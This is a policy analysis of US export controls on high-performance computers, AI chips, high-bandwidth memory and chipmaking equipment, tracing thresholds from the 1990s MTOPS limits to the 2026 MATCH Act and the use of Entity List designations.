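GAO accepted that computers were improving quickly, but found two main faults in the study. First, the researchers had not shown that machines below their lower bound were uncontrollable. They had assumed that American computers would leak to countries of concern and that stopping this would cost too much, but had not estimated the cost. Second, their criteria were vague. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand.

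The second objection concerned the upper bound. The departments had asked the researchers to assess what countries of concern could do with powerful computers, but the study examined only American military uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not collect enough data for the assessment the departments had requested. Officials had not made their own threat assessment, and they could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study found that computers below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled.

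GAO also checked whether tier 3 countries could buy comparable machines elsewhere. It found that American companies dominated the world market and that Japan and Germany had similar controls. The best Chinese computers that officials could confirm reached about 2,500 MTOPS, and India's about 2,000. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

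Reinsch defended the study before the Senate subcommittee on the day GAO published its report. He said the researchers held sales data that they could not print because companies had given it to them in confidence. He accepted that GAO was probably right about foreign suppliers, but said it had answered "the wrong question". He cared more about whether a determined buyer could assemble a powerful computer from chips on sale everywhere, or buy an American one second-hand. A weapons programme might need only a dozen machines, so a country could meet that need without competing with IBM.

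Reinsch's point about small numbers is persuasive, since a weapons laboratory is not an ordinary customer. But confidential data could not help Congress judge whether 7,000 was a better limit than 4,000 or 10,000. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), did not settle the matter either. They found controls still viable but "much weaker than in the past". They had asked the security agencies which countries could make good use of powerful computers, and for which purposes, but received few answers.

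### The law that required a justification

Congress responded to the sales to China and Russia by adding a notice rule to the defence authorisation act for 1998, which it passed in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Reinsch said that the departments objected to about 15 or 16% of notices, and that many of the companies that received objections did not pursue the sale.

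The act also required the President to justify every change in the limit for such countries in a report to Congress. Each report had to cover three subjects:

- how far other countries could supply computers between the old and new limits
- all the militarily significant uses of such computers
- the effect of those uses on American national security.

GAO reviewed the reports and repeatedly found them inadequate. The 1999 report covered availability and military uses, but it discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead of the effect on national security. For the August 2000 change, the administration had a list of 172 military uses that ran on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS, but its report mentioned only 22, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change released. Defense Department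 officials said they had reused an existing study because they lacked the resources for a new one.

The January 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest support. The President's report predicted that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which would come close to that level. When GAO contacted the companies that spring, only Unisys was making one. Commerce had relied on an industry coalition's word without studying foreign supply itself. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) points out that other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS.

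In 2002 the limit overtook the products, after lagging behind them in the late 1990s. There was also little lost trade to recover, because in 2001 Commerce had received only 16 licence applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and had approved all but one.

Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 190,000 threshold on the market and on what they believed the government could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. In terms of the Stanford method, the government was using the lower bound to set the threshold and had stopped looking for an upper bound. The 1999 report had already concluded that no level of performance was too low for significant military use.

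The President could still raise the limit under the act, because GAO could criticise a justification but not block the change. However, the act created a public record that let Congress see that officials were giving up control of militarily useful computers because they thought they had no choice.

### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

By the end of 2000 GAO had concluded that the whole system was ineffective. The limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS, but people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary computers that needed no licence. A cluster is a group of computers on a fast network that work on parts of the same problem. Commerce's technical advisers reported the 70,000 figure in May 1999, when the limit for civilian buyers was still 7,000, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed it in February 2000.

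The parts for a cluster were easy to buy. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. If the ratings could simply be added together, about 20 processors would reach 70,000 MTOPS. Clemson University and the Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country, had both built clusters from standard parts. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China and India also had the necessary expertise.

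The rule had a similar weakness for single machines because it measured each computer as shipped. A company could ship a computer with one processor and three empty slots, and the buyer could later fill the slots with processors that needed no licence. GAO's experts suggested counting the computer's maximum capacity instead, but this would not have stopped anyone from linking several computers together.

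The 70,000 figure overstates how well clusters could replace single high-performance computers. The Los Alamos officials said clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer, although the State Department argued that clustering had made control impossible. By 2002 GAO was citing the difficulty of clustering as a reason not to raise the limit, since a higher limit would give countries of concern machines they had struggled to build themselves.

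GAO's two positions can both be right. A limit on individual machines could not stop a capable country from reaching 70,000 MTOPS, but it could make the work slower and less reliable. That is much less than the rule was meant to achieve, and the effect shrinks as networks and software improve.

The same problem affects AI chips. The 2022 interconnect limit was meant to address it, and MTOPS had no equivalent. In January 2025, BIS introduced limits for many countries on the total computing power each could import, which deal with clusters more directly.

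### Replacing the measure

MTOPS had also become outdated. According to GAO, the rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory. Government, industry and academic experts who met in December 1997 found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. The formula could therefore rate equally capable computers differently.

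Commerce's advisers examined three replacements: counting processors, measuring power consumption and using a standard benchmark. None would have solved the cluster problem. A limit on the number of processors would not need to change each time processors became faster, but the industry could not agree on what counted as a processor.

In July 2002 the Commerce Secretary wrote that dropping MTOPS would require a change in the law. The government adopted a new formula, measured in Weighted TeraFLOPS, in February 2006, more than five years after GAO reported wide agreement that MTOPS was no longer valid. During that time the President raised the MTOPS limit twice. Officials could evidently change the limit much more easily than the metric. The justification for the 2006 change again fell short of the 1998 act's requirements, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance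 Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

### The widening gap in AI chips

The best measurements of how fast the AI chip threshold is ageing come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. They found that computing speed doubled every 1.43 years on 16-bit numbers, or grew by about 62% a year, and every 1.67 years on 32-bit numbers. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

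The researchers then compared the TPP of Nvidia's B300, the best chip available in the United States in 2025, with that of the best chip Nvidia could export to restricted countries:

| Rules | Best exportable chip | B300's advantage in TPP |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | 3.54 times |
| As written in 2025 | H20 | 23.6 times |
| After the US approved H200 exports in December 2025 | H200 | 3.54 times |

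Del Sozzo and colleagues call the first and last figures "interestingly equivalent". They match because the H800 and H200 have the same TPP as the H100.

The 23.6-fold gap in TPP between the B300 and the H20 is the product of two factors. The H100 has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 because of the stricter limits that BIS chose in October 2023, which the 2025 rules retained. The B300 has about 3.54 times the TPP of the H100 because of hardware progress, which required no action by BIS. Under the 2022 rule alone, there would have been no gap in 2023, when the H800 went on sale, and a 3.54-fold gap about two years later.

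Approving the H200 removed the factor of 6.7 but left the other factor, which will keep growing as faster chips arrive. At 62% a year, a fixed limit falls behind by a factor of about 11 in five years. The research group Epoch AI estimated slower growth of 36% a year from a wider range of chips, which would give a factor of about 4.7. The H200 rule also limits memory bandwidth, and that limit should fall behind less than half as fast as the limit on computing power if the MIT trends continue.

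Chinese developers can buy more chips and link them, so a 23.6-fold gap in TPP per chip does not imply an equal gap in total computing power. Per dollar, the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. These ratios are a better guide to the extra cost for a buyer with enough money, although they leave out electricity and the cost of connecting more chips. Because Nvidia rarely publishes prices, the per-dollar ratios are also less certain than the performance ratios.

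The comparison assumes that buyers have no other supplier. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than the Ascend 910C, made by the Chinese company Huawei. If so, the best chip available in China was already much closer to the H200 than to the H20. Supply was small, however, because Huawei's production capacity was about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025. The figure of 23.6 is also based on the written threshold and does not account for the April 2025 letter that required a licence for the H20.

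The researchers doubt that any such gap will last. Their main historical example is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop the technology from spreading to Europe and the United States. The computer controls are a closer comparison, and their record is mixed. Goodman and colleagues judged that the controls had worked "beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, with few known cases of covert acquisition, and lost their effectiveness only when powerful computers became small, cheap and common.

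### Ordinary processors cross the line

AI chips are still less common than PCs were in the 1990s, but the threshold has begun to cover some central processing units (CPUs), a more ordinary product. CPUs are the general-purpose processors that run the main programs on computers and servers. CSET analysed more than 900 chip products and found that three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to fall in the band that requires advance notice.

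BIS probably did not intend this. Its list of the chip types the rule covers omits CPUs, although a separate, broader control that it updated at the same time mentions them. But the legal test is performance, so a CPU above the limits still needs a licence.

Designers are raising the TPP of CPUs by adding circuits for AI calculations. Running a model on the CPU avoids the delay of sending data to a separate AI chip, and programmers find the code easier to write. The Chinese cloud company Alibaba has advertised recent Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models. CSET expects the share of CPUs above the threshold to grow.

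Exporters will also find it harder to score a CPU, because manufacturers rarely publish the number of operations per second. They have to multiply the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Suppose a CPU has 64 cores, each performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Its normal clock speed is 2 gigahertz, and it can run all its cores at 3 gigahertz when well cooled:

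TPP at 2 GHz = 64 × 2,048 × 2 ÷ 1,000 × 8 ≈ 2,097

TPP at 3 GHz = 64 × 2,048 × 3 ÷ 1,000 × 8 ≈ 3,146

This hypothetical CPU falls outside the AI chip entry if it is rated at its lower clock speed, but exporting it to China requires advance notice if it is rated at the higher one. The rule calls for the theoretical maximum, which suggests using the higher speed, though CSET found that BIS had not told companies which to use.

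If BIS keeps CPUs under the rule, CSET expects Intel and AMD to sell versions for China with the AI circuits disabled. Intel disabled similar circuits on processors it launched in 2021. Chinese customers might still turn to domestic suppliers for fear of wider restrictions, and China provided 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023. If BIS exempts CPUs, Chinese companies could use them to run models and save their scarce AI chips for training.

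In the 1990s officials could free ordinary computers from controls by raising a single number. That would work badly now, because some CPUs have a higher TPP than the H20. A limit high enough to free those CPUs would also free AI chips with the same TPP. To release only CPUs, BIS would have to name them as an exception and decide how much AI circuitry a chip can contain before it stops counting as a CPU.

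## How do itemised lists of chipmaking equipment work, and do they keep up?

A factory makes chips by repeating a few operations hundreds of times. It lays a thin film on a silicon wafer, prints a pattern on it with light, etches away part of the film, then cleans and measures the result. Each operation needs its own type of machine, and a factory that lacks any one type cannot make chips. Most types have only a few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Its main rivals in older machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) are Nikon and Canon of Japan. Most other advanced tools come from Tokyo Electron of Japan and three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

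A government can therefore do a lot by naming a few machines. A general threshold would also be hard to write. Officials can rank AI chips by TPP because the chips all do the same arithmetic, but they have no single number for comparing an etching machine with a microscope. They have to describe each type of machine and choose limits that suit it.

Listing tools is difficult because most of them work for old chips as well as new ones. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, BIS therefore divides them into two groups. Tools useful only for advanced chips, mostly listed under entries 3B001 and 3B002, need a licence for export to anywhere in China. A much larger group, which CSIS calls "node-agnostic", needs a licence only for certain buyers and uses. A node is a generation of manufacturing, named by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers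 for newer generations. For processors, BIS treats nodes of about 16 nanometres and below as advanced.

### One lithography entry, parameter by parameter

Entry 3B001.f.1 covers lithography machines, which print the patterns. A machine whose light has a wavelength below 193 nanometres needs a licence whatever its other specifications. ASML's EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so they all fall inside. A machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more falls inside only if it meets two further conditions:

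- a minimum resolvable feature size of 45 nanometres or less
- a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nanometres or less.

The exporter calculates the feature size with a formula:

feature size = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, reach 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Their feature size is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 35.7 nanometres. A "dry" machine with an aperture of 0.93 has a feature size of 51.9 nanometres, so the entry doesn't cover it.

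Overlay is the error in placing one printed layer on top of another, measured with the wafer on the same holder (the chuck) each time. This figure separates one immersion machine from the next:

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Feature size (nm) | Overlay (nm) | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML EUV machines | 13.5 | Not needed | Not needed | All buyers |
| ASML NXT:2000i | 193 | 35.7 | 1.4 | All buyers |
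| ASML NXT:1980Di | 193 | 35.7 | 1.6 | Certain buyers and uses |
| Dry machine, aperture 0.93 | 193 | 51.9 | Any | Outside this entry |

The NXT:2000i and the NXT:1980Di differ by 0.2 nanometres, about the width of a silicon atom. Officials told CSIS that the country-wide limit starts at the NXT:2000i.

Overlay matters because of multipatterning, in which a factory prints a dense pattern in two or more passes. This lets an immersion machine make much finer chips than it could in one pass. Each pass has to line up with the last, so a machine with poor overlay ruins more chips, but an overlay of 1.6 nanometres is not poor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC used multipatterning to make its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV. CSIS credits the same technique for the 7-nanometre chips of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, including AI chips for Huawei. The cut-off therefore covers too few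 machines to stop production at 7 nanometres, and mainly makes it slower and more wasteful.

The entry for machines that print chip patterns with light, like the one for thermal cameras, covers better models of the same type from their first day on sale. It doesn't cover machines that stamp the patterns, so officials wrote a separate paragraph for those.

### How the lists grew

The oldest and narrowest restriction on this equipment covers EUV machines. They were already on the Wassenaar list, and the Dutch government has withheld a licence to ship them to China since 2019. No Chinese factory has received an EUV machine from ASML.

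In October 2022 the United States added an entry, 3B090, for machines that it considered essential to making advanced chips. Most of these machines deposit thin films. The same rule barred American companies from knowingly supplying almost anything to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and restricted how American citizens and residents could support those factories. But Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell comparable machines.

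Japan closed part of the gap on 23 July 2023 with a list of 23 types of equipment. The Dutch list took effect on 1 September and covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, along with some deposition tools. Neither list named China. The delay was nine and a half months for Japan and almost eleven for the Netherlands, even though both were negotiating with Washington for much of that time.

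The American revision of October 2023 moved the contents of 3B090 into 3B001 and 3B002, added more machines and extended the licence requirement to Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also covered machines that the new Dutch list left out, such as the NXT:1980Di. BIS claimed authority over foreign-made immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced factory. For about ten months, ASML needed US permission for sales that its own government did not control. The Dutch government took over that licensing in September 2024, when it extended its list to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

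Japan added some electron microscopes and the technology for a newer transistor design in 2024. The Netherlands added measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

The largest American expansion came in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on new kinds of machines and on high-bandwidth memory, and a companion rule added 140 companies to the Entity List. The newly listed equipment includes tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections through stacked memory chips, and node-agnostic tools that help with multipatterning.

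| Gap | When it opened | Control that answered it | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese tools matching restricted American ones | October 2022 | Japanese list, July 2023 | 9.5 months |
| Dutch tools matching restricted American ones | October 2022 | Dutch list, September 2023 | About 11 months |
| Older immersion machines for advanced factories | September 2023 (Dutch list) | US rule, November 2023 | About 2.5 months |
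| Multipatterning at 7 nanometres | July 2022 (analysts identify a SMIC chip) | US rule, December 2024 | About 29 months |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | October 2022 (first chip rule) | US rule, December 2024 | About 26 months |

The lag for multipatterning depends on the starting date. It is about 15 months if counted from August 2023, when Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. Whichever date is used, the lists were no faster than the AI chip threshold, which took 8 to 14 months to cover Nvidia's redesigned chips.

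Nvidia designed new products around a published performance threshold, but toolmakers mostly did not need new designs, because the machines that Chinese factories wanted were already on sale and officials had left them off the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have listed them earlier, but a broader list would also have stopped sales to factories making chips for cars and appliances. BIS wrote in 2024 that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

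### Buyers in disguise

A rule that depends on the buyer works only if the seller knows who the buyer is. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC set up networks of shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that toolmakers were selling "basically every tool they offer" to China, because most tools for 7-nanometre chips can plausibly serve a 28-nanometre factory. An exporter therefore has little chance of disproving a buyer's claim that a machine is for 28-nanometre chips.

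Exporters asked the government to name the factories, much as suppliers to Chinese supercomputer centres had done. BIS agreed that this would help and named many of them in the companion rule of December 2024. It also published eight new warning signs that exporters must look for. BIS has only a few hundred employees overseeing exports, so it depends heavily on the companies' own checks.

The location of a toolmaker's factory mattered too. American toolmakers had moved some production abroad, partly to keep shipping to China lawfully. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment. Almost every machine contains such a chip, so the rule could in principle reach toolmakers anywhere, including in China. BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea, Taiwan,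 Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not exempt, so the rule applies to their toolmakers.

### Early purchases, spare parts and repairs

A chipmaking machine bought before a rule takes effect can keep producing chips for decades, so early purchases of machines undermine controls more than early purchases of chips do. Chinese buyers had plenty of warning. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States reached an understanding in January 2023, half a year before the first allied list took effect, and ASML kept shipping some of its restricted machines under existing licences until the end of that year.

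ASML's Chinese revenue rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. Stockpiling probably accounts for some of the increase, but not all. ASML said it was delivering old orders for machines to make mature chips, which it couldn't fill earlier because customers elsewhere were taking most of its machines.

Machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. Since 2022, the United States has restricted what its own citizens and companies can do at advanced Chinese factories, but that restriction doesn't cover a Dutch or Japanese engineer working for a foreign toolmaker. So an allied government can refuse to license a new machine while its companies keep the existing ones running.

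A list of finished machines also leaves out components, so Chinese toolmakers can use foreign parts to build machines that the list would stop them from buying whole. A list of parts is much harder to write, since a pump or power supply may have many uses. In 2024 BIS named Chinese toolmakers as well as chip factories, so that suppliers would need a licence to sell to them. This avoids having to describe every part, but it covers only the companies named.

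### A memory threshold inside a list

The memory control of December 2024 describes one kind of product and then sets a performance limit for it. BIS added it to the AI chip entry as paragraph 3A090.c. The measure is memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the package or stack in mm²

High-bandwidth memory needs a licence for export to China if its bandwidth density is above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Every stack in production when the rule was introduced exceeded that. An early HBM2 stack, at 256 GB/s and about 92 square millimetres, has a density of 2.8. A later HBM3 stack, at 819 GB/s and about 120 square millimetres, has a density of 6.8.

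A licence exception loosens the control for stacks below 3.3. This older memory can still go to China, but only if the seller deals directly with the final user and the buyer does not use it for AI. CSIS therefore treats 3.3 as the point where the country-wide restriction begins. That cutoff allows HBM2, which reached the market in 2016, and blocks HBM2e and everything after it.

This limit is harder to design around than TPP. To bring an HBM3 stack below 3.3 without slowing it down, a manufacturer would have to spread it over about 250 square millimetres, twice its normal area. That would be expensive, because the stacks have to sit close to the processor. Slowing the memory down would also lower the density, but customers buy HBM for its speed. The limit automatically covers later generations of HBM. It doesn't cover other types of memory, which a chip designer could use instead but would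 lose a lot of speed by doing so.

The control is hard to get around partly because it covers few suppliers. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market, and the two Korean companies fall under American rules because they use American equipment. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that this memory makes up about half of the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Huawei was buying most of its supply from Samsung.

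But BIS left the memory uncontrolled for more than two years after restricting the chips that use it. Chinese companies stockpiled it in 2024 as rumours of a control spread, and until April 2025 they could still get it inside Nvidia's H20.

### What the toolmakers lost

When the first rules appeared in October 2022, Lam Research estimated that they would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023. KLA estimated $600 million to $900 million. Yet the toolmakers' annual reports show that their dependence on China soon increased:

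| Company | China's share of sales, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| KLA | 29% | 27% | 43% |

These are financial years, which end in June for Lam and KLA and in October for Applied Materials. China's share also rose at Tokyo Electron, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40% the following year.

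Because the lists were narrow, the toolmakers could replace lost sales to advanced factories with sales to factories making older chips. The controls may still have reduced their revenue, since they might otherwise have sold to both groups. A high share also partly reflects weak demand elsewhere in 2023, when memory makers in other countries cut their spending.

The December 2024 rules had a modest effect on the three American companies. Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in sales in its 2025 financial year, while Lam expected to lose about $700 million and KLA about $500 million in calendar 2025. These expected losses total $1.6 billion, or roughly 3% of the companies' sales. China's share of sales then fell to between 30% and 34% for all three in their 2025 financial years, though much of that fall probably came from the end of a buying surge rather than from the rules.

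ASML now has less to lose in China than it did in 2024. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts Chinese customers at about one-fifth of its net revenue. China is still a large market for ASML, and most of its sales there are of machines that the lists currently allow.

### Should equipment come before chips?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that controlling equipment does more at less cost than controlling chips. As a rough illustration, an immersion machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 1.75 million exposures a year. If each finished wafer needs 50 exposures and yields 30 working AI chips, the machine can support production of about a million chips a year. Blocking the export of one machine could therefore matter as much as blocking a million chips, provided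 the factory has no substitute for the machine.

Restricting chips also gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Restricting equipment hinders those chipmakers. The two controls can support each other, and CSIS sees little point in restricting chips if China can buy the machines to make them.

China's output of AI chips in 2025 mostly supports the argument. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Late in 2025 Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, forecast that Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to about 4% in 2026 because Nvidia was growing faster. Even the 2025 output depended partly on foreign suppliers. Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC through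 intermediaries and had stocks of Korean memory.

It is harder to say which control was responsible. If the round numbers above are roughly right, SMIC already had enough immersion machines to make far more than 200,000 AI chips. The limits were more likely a low yield of working chips, competition from phone processors for the same factory, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The refusal to sell EUV machines explains some of the low yield, because multipatterning adds steps at which a chip can fail. The memory shortage comes from a control on a component rather than a machine, although China would need fewer imports if it had the tools to make that memory well.

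The evidence favours restricting a few inputs that China cannot replace, whether or not they are machines. The clearest success has been the restriction on EUV machines, a single type of machine from a single supplier, which began before China had any. Controls have been much less successful for tools that can make both older and advanced chips, which Chinese factories could buy for one purpose and use for another.

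The lower cost is also less certain than the toolmakers' sales suggest. The toolmakers offset their losses because the lists left most of the Chinese market open. A list broad enough to stop 7-nanometre production would have to cover many of the machines whose sales generated the revenue in the table above.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed an itemised list of chipmaking equipment in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The act would give allies a deadline to adopt the American equipment controls and extend American law to their companies if they did not. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies the act's main targets as ASML, Nikon and Canon, whose sales to China put American toolmakers at a disadvantage.

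The bill as introduced would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, named five Chinese companies in the law itself and given allies 150 days to follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The replacement text prepared for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allowed 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension. That is close to the time Japan and the Netherlands took in 2023.

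The April text combines a list with a general test. Officials would have to review the market every year and identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines or components that China and other countries of concern do not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. An item could join the list because China cannot make it, even if no earlier rule described it. The list must include at least everything in 3B001 and 3B002, plus immersion machines that meet the limits in entry 3B993, disregarding the one on overlay. Dropping the overlay limit would extend the restriction on the NXT:1980Di from certain buyers to all of China.

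The U.S. House of Representatives text also addresses the gaps in controls on parts and repairs. It would require officials to consider components such as light sources, lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place. It would also require a licence for any servicing at an advanced Chinese factory, including remote software updates, training and troubleshooting. Factories that foreign companies already own in China, including the Korean memory makers' plants, would be exempt.

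If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to control the ally's exports directly or restrict the American components in its machines. The threat is practical because ASML makes light sources for its machines in California. The department could lift the American control once the ally adopted an equivalent, and would have 60 days to restore it if the ally later weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

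The drafters recognised that the long deadline would give China time to stockpile machines. To grant the 60-day extension, officials would have to explain what they had done to prevent this. But Chinese buyers have known about the bill since April 2026, and some of the equipment it covers has remained legal to buy since then.

The bill could also cost allied companies much more than the existing lists. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable, and its trade minister planned talks in Washington in the second week of December (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

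By then the bill had become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had suggested that it was too broad and might slip to 2027, but House leaders included it in the text they released on 8 December 2026. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), McGuire said that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that China can now buy. The bill was not yet law on 9 December, but *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) reported that day that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

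## How fast can a government act by naming one product or one buyer?

BIS can stop a sale on the day it decides to, either by sending a private letter to the exporter or by adding the buyer to the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations. But officials first have to identify the product or buyer and agree to act, which took a year or more in the main AI chip cases.

### A letter to one company

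BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use, even if no published rule requires one. A senior BIS official can issue the letter if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a use the regulations restrict, such as a Chinese supercomputer or a foreign military programme. BIS does not have to publish the letter, invite comments or prove that anyone has broken a rule. The official can give notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

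When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposes a license requirement by letter, it applies as soon as the company has notice of it, but only to that company. A competitor with an equivalent product can keep selling until BIS writes to it too or publishes a rule. Letters therefore work best in markets with very few suppliers, such as AI chips. In August 2022, BIS used a letter to stop Nvidia's sales of the A100 and H100 to China, six weeks before it issued a public rule.

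### The H20 letter and its reversal

Nvidia began taking orders for the H20 in early 2024. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to send the chip to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or to any other country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia disclosed this to investors six days later, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*.

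The letter combined a named product with a small performance threshold. TPP leaves out memory and interconnect, the H20's two strengths, so BIS used the chip's own figures for them as new limits. To avoid the restriction, Nvidia would have had to slow down those features, because renaming the chip or disabling more of its computing circuits would not have been enough. The government also restricted the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. How BIS would have treated a chip with slower memory and faster interconnect is less clear, because "combination" could mean several things and BIS did not publish the letter.

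The letter took effect immediately, but it came about 14 months after the H20's launch. BIS had taken less time to cover the A800 and H800 by rewriting the threshold. The press reported on the H20 in November 2023, so officials could have sent the same letter before Nvidia delivered any of the chips. A letter takes little time to draft, so most of the delay probably came from deciding whether to restrict the chip.

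The government relaxed the control about four months later. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the government signalled it might allow H20 sales as part of a truce in its trade war with China. In August it granted licences for certain Chinese customers, according to a company filing quoted in Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings*. Officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue, but had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under those licences by the time of the filing. NVIDIA (2025) had already reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

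BIS made this change by starting to grant some of the licences Nvidia still needed. It did not have to withdraw the letter or amend a rule. Officials had imposed the control without a public rule and could relax it the same way, so it was hard for Nvidia, its customers and its competitors to plan.

### How BIS lists a buyer

An interagency committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and it includes members from the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe an organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or is likely to, but it does not need a conviction or proof that the organisation broke export law. A majority can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

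A listing, like BIS's other rules, needs no advance notice or public comment and can take effect immediately, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) explains. A listed organisation can ask to be removed, and BIS estimates that preparing the request takes 15 hours.

Despite the unanimity rule, a listed company can sometimes get relief quickly. In October 2025 BIS listed Chinese businesses owned by Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic components. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that Arrow took action in response and received permission to resume normal business ten days later.

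A listing can take effect sooner than a performance threshold. On 17 October 2023, BIS listed two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, with a presumption of denial. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) note in *All In* that the listing took effect that day. The revised chip threshold, which BIS released at the same time, took effect a month later for most purposes.

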